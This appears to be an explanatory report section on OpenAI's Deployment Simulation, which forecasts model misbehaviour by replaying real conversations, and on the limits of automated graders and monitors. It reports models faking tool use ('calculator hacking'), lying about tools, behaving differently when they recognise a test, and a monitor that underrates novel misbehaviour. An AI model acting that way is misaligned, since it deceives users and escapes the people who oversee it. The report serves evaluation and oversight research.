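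Across the three launches, forecasts and production rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will correlate well. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error is more useful, and according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

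The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, but it tripled.

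To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again to its own users' conversations. Because the messages came from the model's actual users, any remaining error had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because they had generated replies with different software from what serves users, which they have since corrected. They calculate that a perfectly realistic simulation would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most, but only another launch can test that.

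The best evidence for the audit in step three also comes from calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed the behaviour before release. But this was one fairly common behaviour, and they already knew about it when they ran the check.

Simulating a coding agent is harder because the agent edits files and contacts outside services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict, so OpenAI had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a detector mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected by chance, when the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only services.

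OpenAI has since used this approach on its employees' coding work. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, though nearly always in minor ways. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* cites a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are based on the work of one company's programmers and may not apply to the public.

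### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

A low failure rate in testing means little if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The AI newsletter Transformer reported that the independent evaluator Apollo Research, after testing GPT-6 Astra, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment because it so often showed awareness of being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that finding no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

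Conversations from Deployment Simulation look much more like real ones. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or a test.

| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Model reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Conventional tests, by group | 98.9–100% | 0.84–76% |

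The conventional tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When GPT-5.2 misidentified a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The conventional tests in this comparison were mathematics and coding benchmarks, question sets and staged scenarios. They didn't include the hard prompts from OpenAI's system cards, which also come from real conversations and may be just as hard to recognise as tests. So the result is a good reason to base tests on real traffic, but it doesn't show that a random sample of traffic is harder to recognise as a test than a hand-picked one.

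### What people still have to judge

In Deployment Simulation, people choose the categories of misbehavior that software then counts. The 20 categories do not include sycophancy, the fault in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, although two cover encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions. A model that praised every bad business plan might not raise any of the 20 rates, so catching it would depend on the audit.

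People also have to notice when a grader misapplies a definition. GPT-5.5 seemed to do much worse than GPT-5.4 on hard prompts about hate, failing 13.2% of them compared with 5.7%. OpenAI found that the result came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations. The company also suspects in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that the software that removes personal details from conversations may lead a grader to see fabricated facts where there are none.

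Comparing a forecast with production data doesn't reveal the graders' mistakes, because the same graders produce both numbers. If a grader misses half of a model's lies about its tools, a forecast of 100 per 100,000 could match the measured rate exactly while the true rate was 200 per 100,000. Only comparing the grader's labels with careful human labels can expose the error.

Checking that a grader is consistent can't replace comparing its scores with human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small language models score 300 responses three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses and the other for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.28 and 0.34. The nine raters agreed almost perfectly with one another, so human inconsistency can't explain the low correlations. But the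 graders had only 7 and 8 billion parameters and were judging answers from a version of GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about the models that developers now use.

Stronger graders also matched people poorly in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored how thoroughly another model had analysed human rights cases. The graders agreed moderately with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41), but their scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average score from three senior law students. The researchers conclude that the graders are reliable but not valid.

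That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the students' own alpha was 0.09. They rated nearly everything 4 or 5 out of 5, and even a perfect grader's scores would correlate with their average at only about 0.5. The study shows that agreement among graders is no substitute for agreement with people, but it doesn't establish whether the graders or the students were closer to the truth.

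Automated graders can agree well with people when both apply the same specific criteria. Bentley and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with varying levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation on a form with 30 defined items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear question about safety. Agreement among the clinicians had an alpha of 0.77, and an automated grader using the same items reached 0.81 against their consensus. The clinicians had mixed views on how realistic the simulated users were, so the study provides stronger evidence for the grader than for the realism of the conversations. Most of the researchers worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test.

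A grader can agree with individual people more than they agree with each other. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), the correlation was 0.49 between a person and the grader but 0.41 between two people. This gap would tend to appear if people's scores varied at random and the grader's didn't, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the grader has better judgement.

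An average can also hide the cases where a grader is weakest. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models assist with research misconduct. Three people labelled 1,000 responses, and all three agreed on 88.3% of them. They agreed least, both with each other and with the automated graders, on requests with a covert purpose. A developer should therefore check a grader separately on each kind of case.

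Graders have the most trouble with novel misbehaviour, because their instructions don't describe it. OpenAI tested the monitor for its internal coding agents by deleting the description of one kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, then showing it examples of that kind. The examples had all been rated 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Without the description, the monitor still rated 95% of them at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. At the time, OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so more than half of these examples would probably not have reached a person. The company said it was developing ways to send reviewers unusual cases with lower ratings.

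### Harms that the simulation misses

OpenAI doesn't expect Deployment Simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Below that rate, a model that answers a billion messages a day could still fail up to 5,000 times a day. Developers can find more failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling when they estimate the overall rate. For example, suppose a classifier picks out the riskiest 1% of conversations, and a developer simulates 10,000 of those and 10,000 of the rest. If there are 50 failures in the risky group and none in the other, the estimated overall rate is 1% × 0.5%, or 5 per 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 20,000 conversations would contain about one failure on average.

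This design measures the expected risk well but unexpected ones much less precisely. If 10,000 ordinary conversations contain no failures, the true rate among them could still be as high as about 0.03%, which would add 30 failures per 100,000, six times the original estimate.

Other methods look for rare replies to a given prompt, since a model may answer safely thousands of times before it fails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes a form of weighted sampling for this. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a model fails from a less safe variant of it, which fails often enough to study. Their method needed about a thirtieth as many responses as ordinary sampling, though they tested it on a small model, Qwen 3 4B.

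Deployment Simulation also regenerates only one reply, after a conversation that the old model helped to write. If a new model is slightly more flattering, the user may confide more in it, and its tenth reply may be worse than its first. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This result is reassuring for common faults but less so for harms that build up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless by itself but worrying after earlier signs of distress, even if those signs came in a separate conversation.

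Users can change what they ask after a release, especially if the new model has new tools. Old conversations contain no requests for an ability that didn't exist yet. Usage also shifts from week to week without a new model. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that variation. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent traffic.

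OpenAI sampled conversations only from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts, its own employees, software that connects to the model directly, and conversations with attached files. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions. If the excluded conversations made up 30% of traffic and the model misbehaved five times as often in them as in the rest, the overall rate would be 2.2 times the estimate.

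### What outsiders can measure

Independent researchers can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can apply the same method to public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had three versions of GPT-5 write a new final reply to each of 100,000 of these conversations. Their estimates differed from production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which would misbehave less, while guessing would be right about half the time.

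That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but it would be a weak basis for approving a release. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. For misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which WildChat hardly covers, they put the errors at about 37 times the size of the others. But their average error across all kinds of misalignment, most of which they class as tool-related, was only a factor of 3.6, so a few extreme cases may account for the 37-fold difference.

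Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which can show whether a false statement was deliberate. Without this reasoning, the original study's average error in estimating misalignment rates rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

Public conversations allow comparisons between companies' models, even though the companies can't share their users' data with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit of staged scenarios. However, GPT-5.4 and the second judge they tried are both from OpenAI, as are some of the models being judged. The ranking also can't show how often any of these models misbehaves in deployment,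 which each company would have to measure on its own production traffic.
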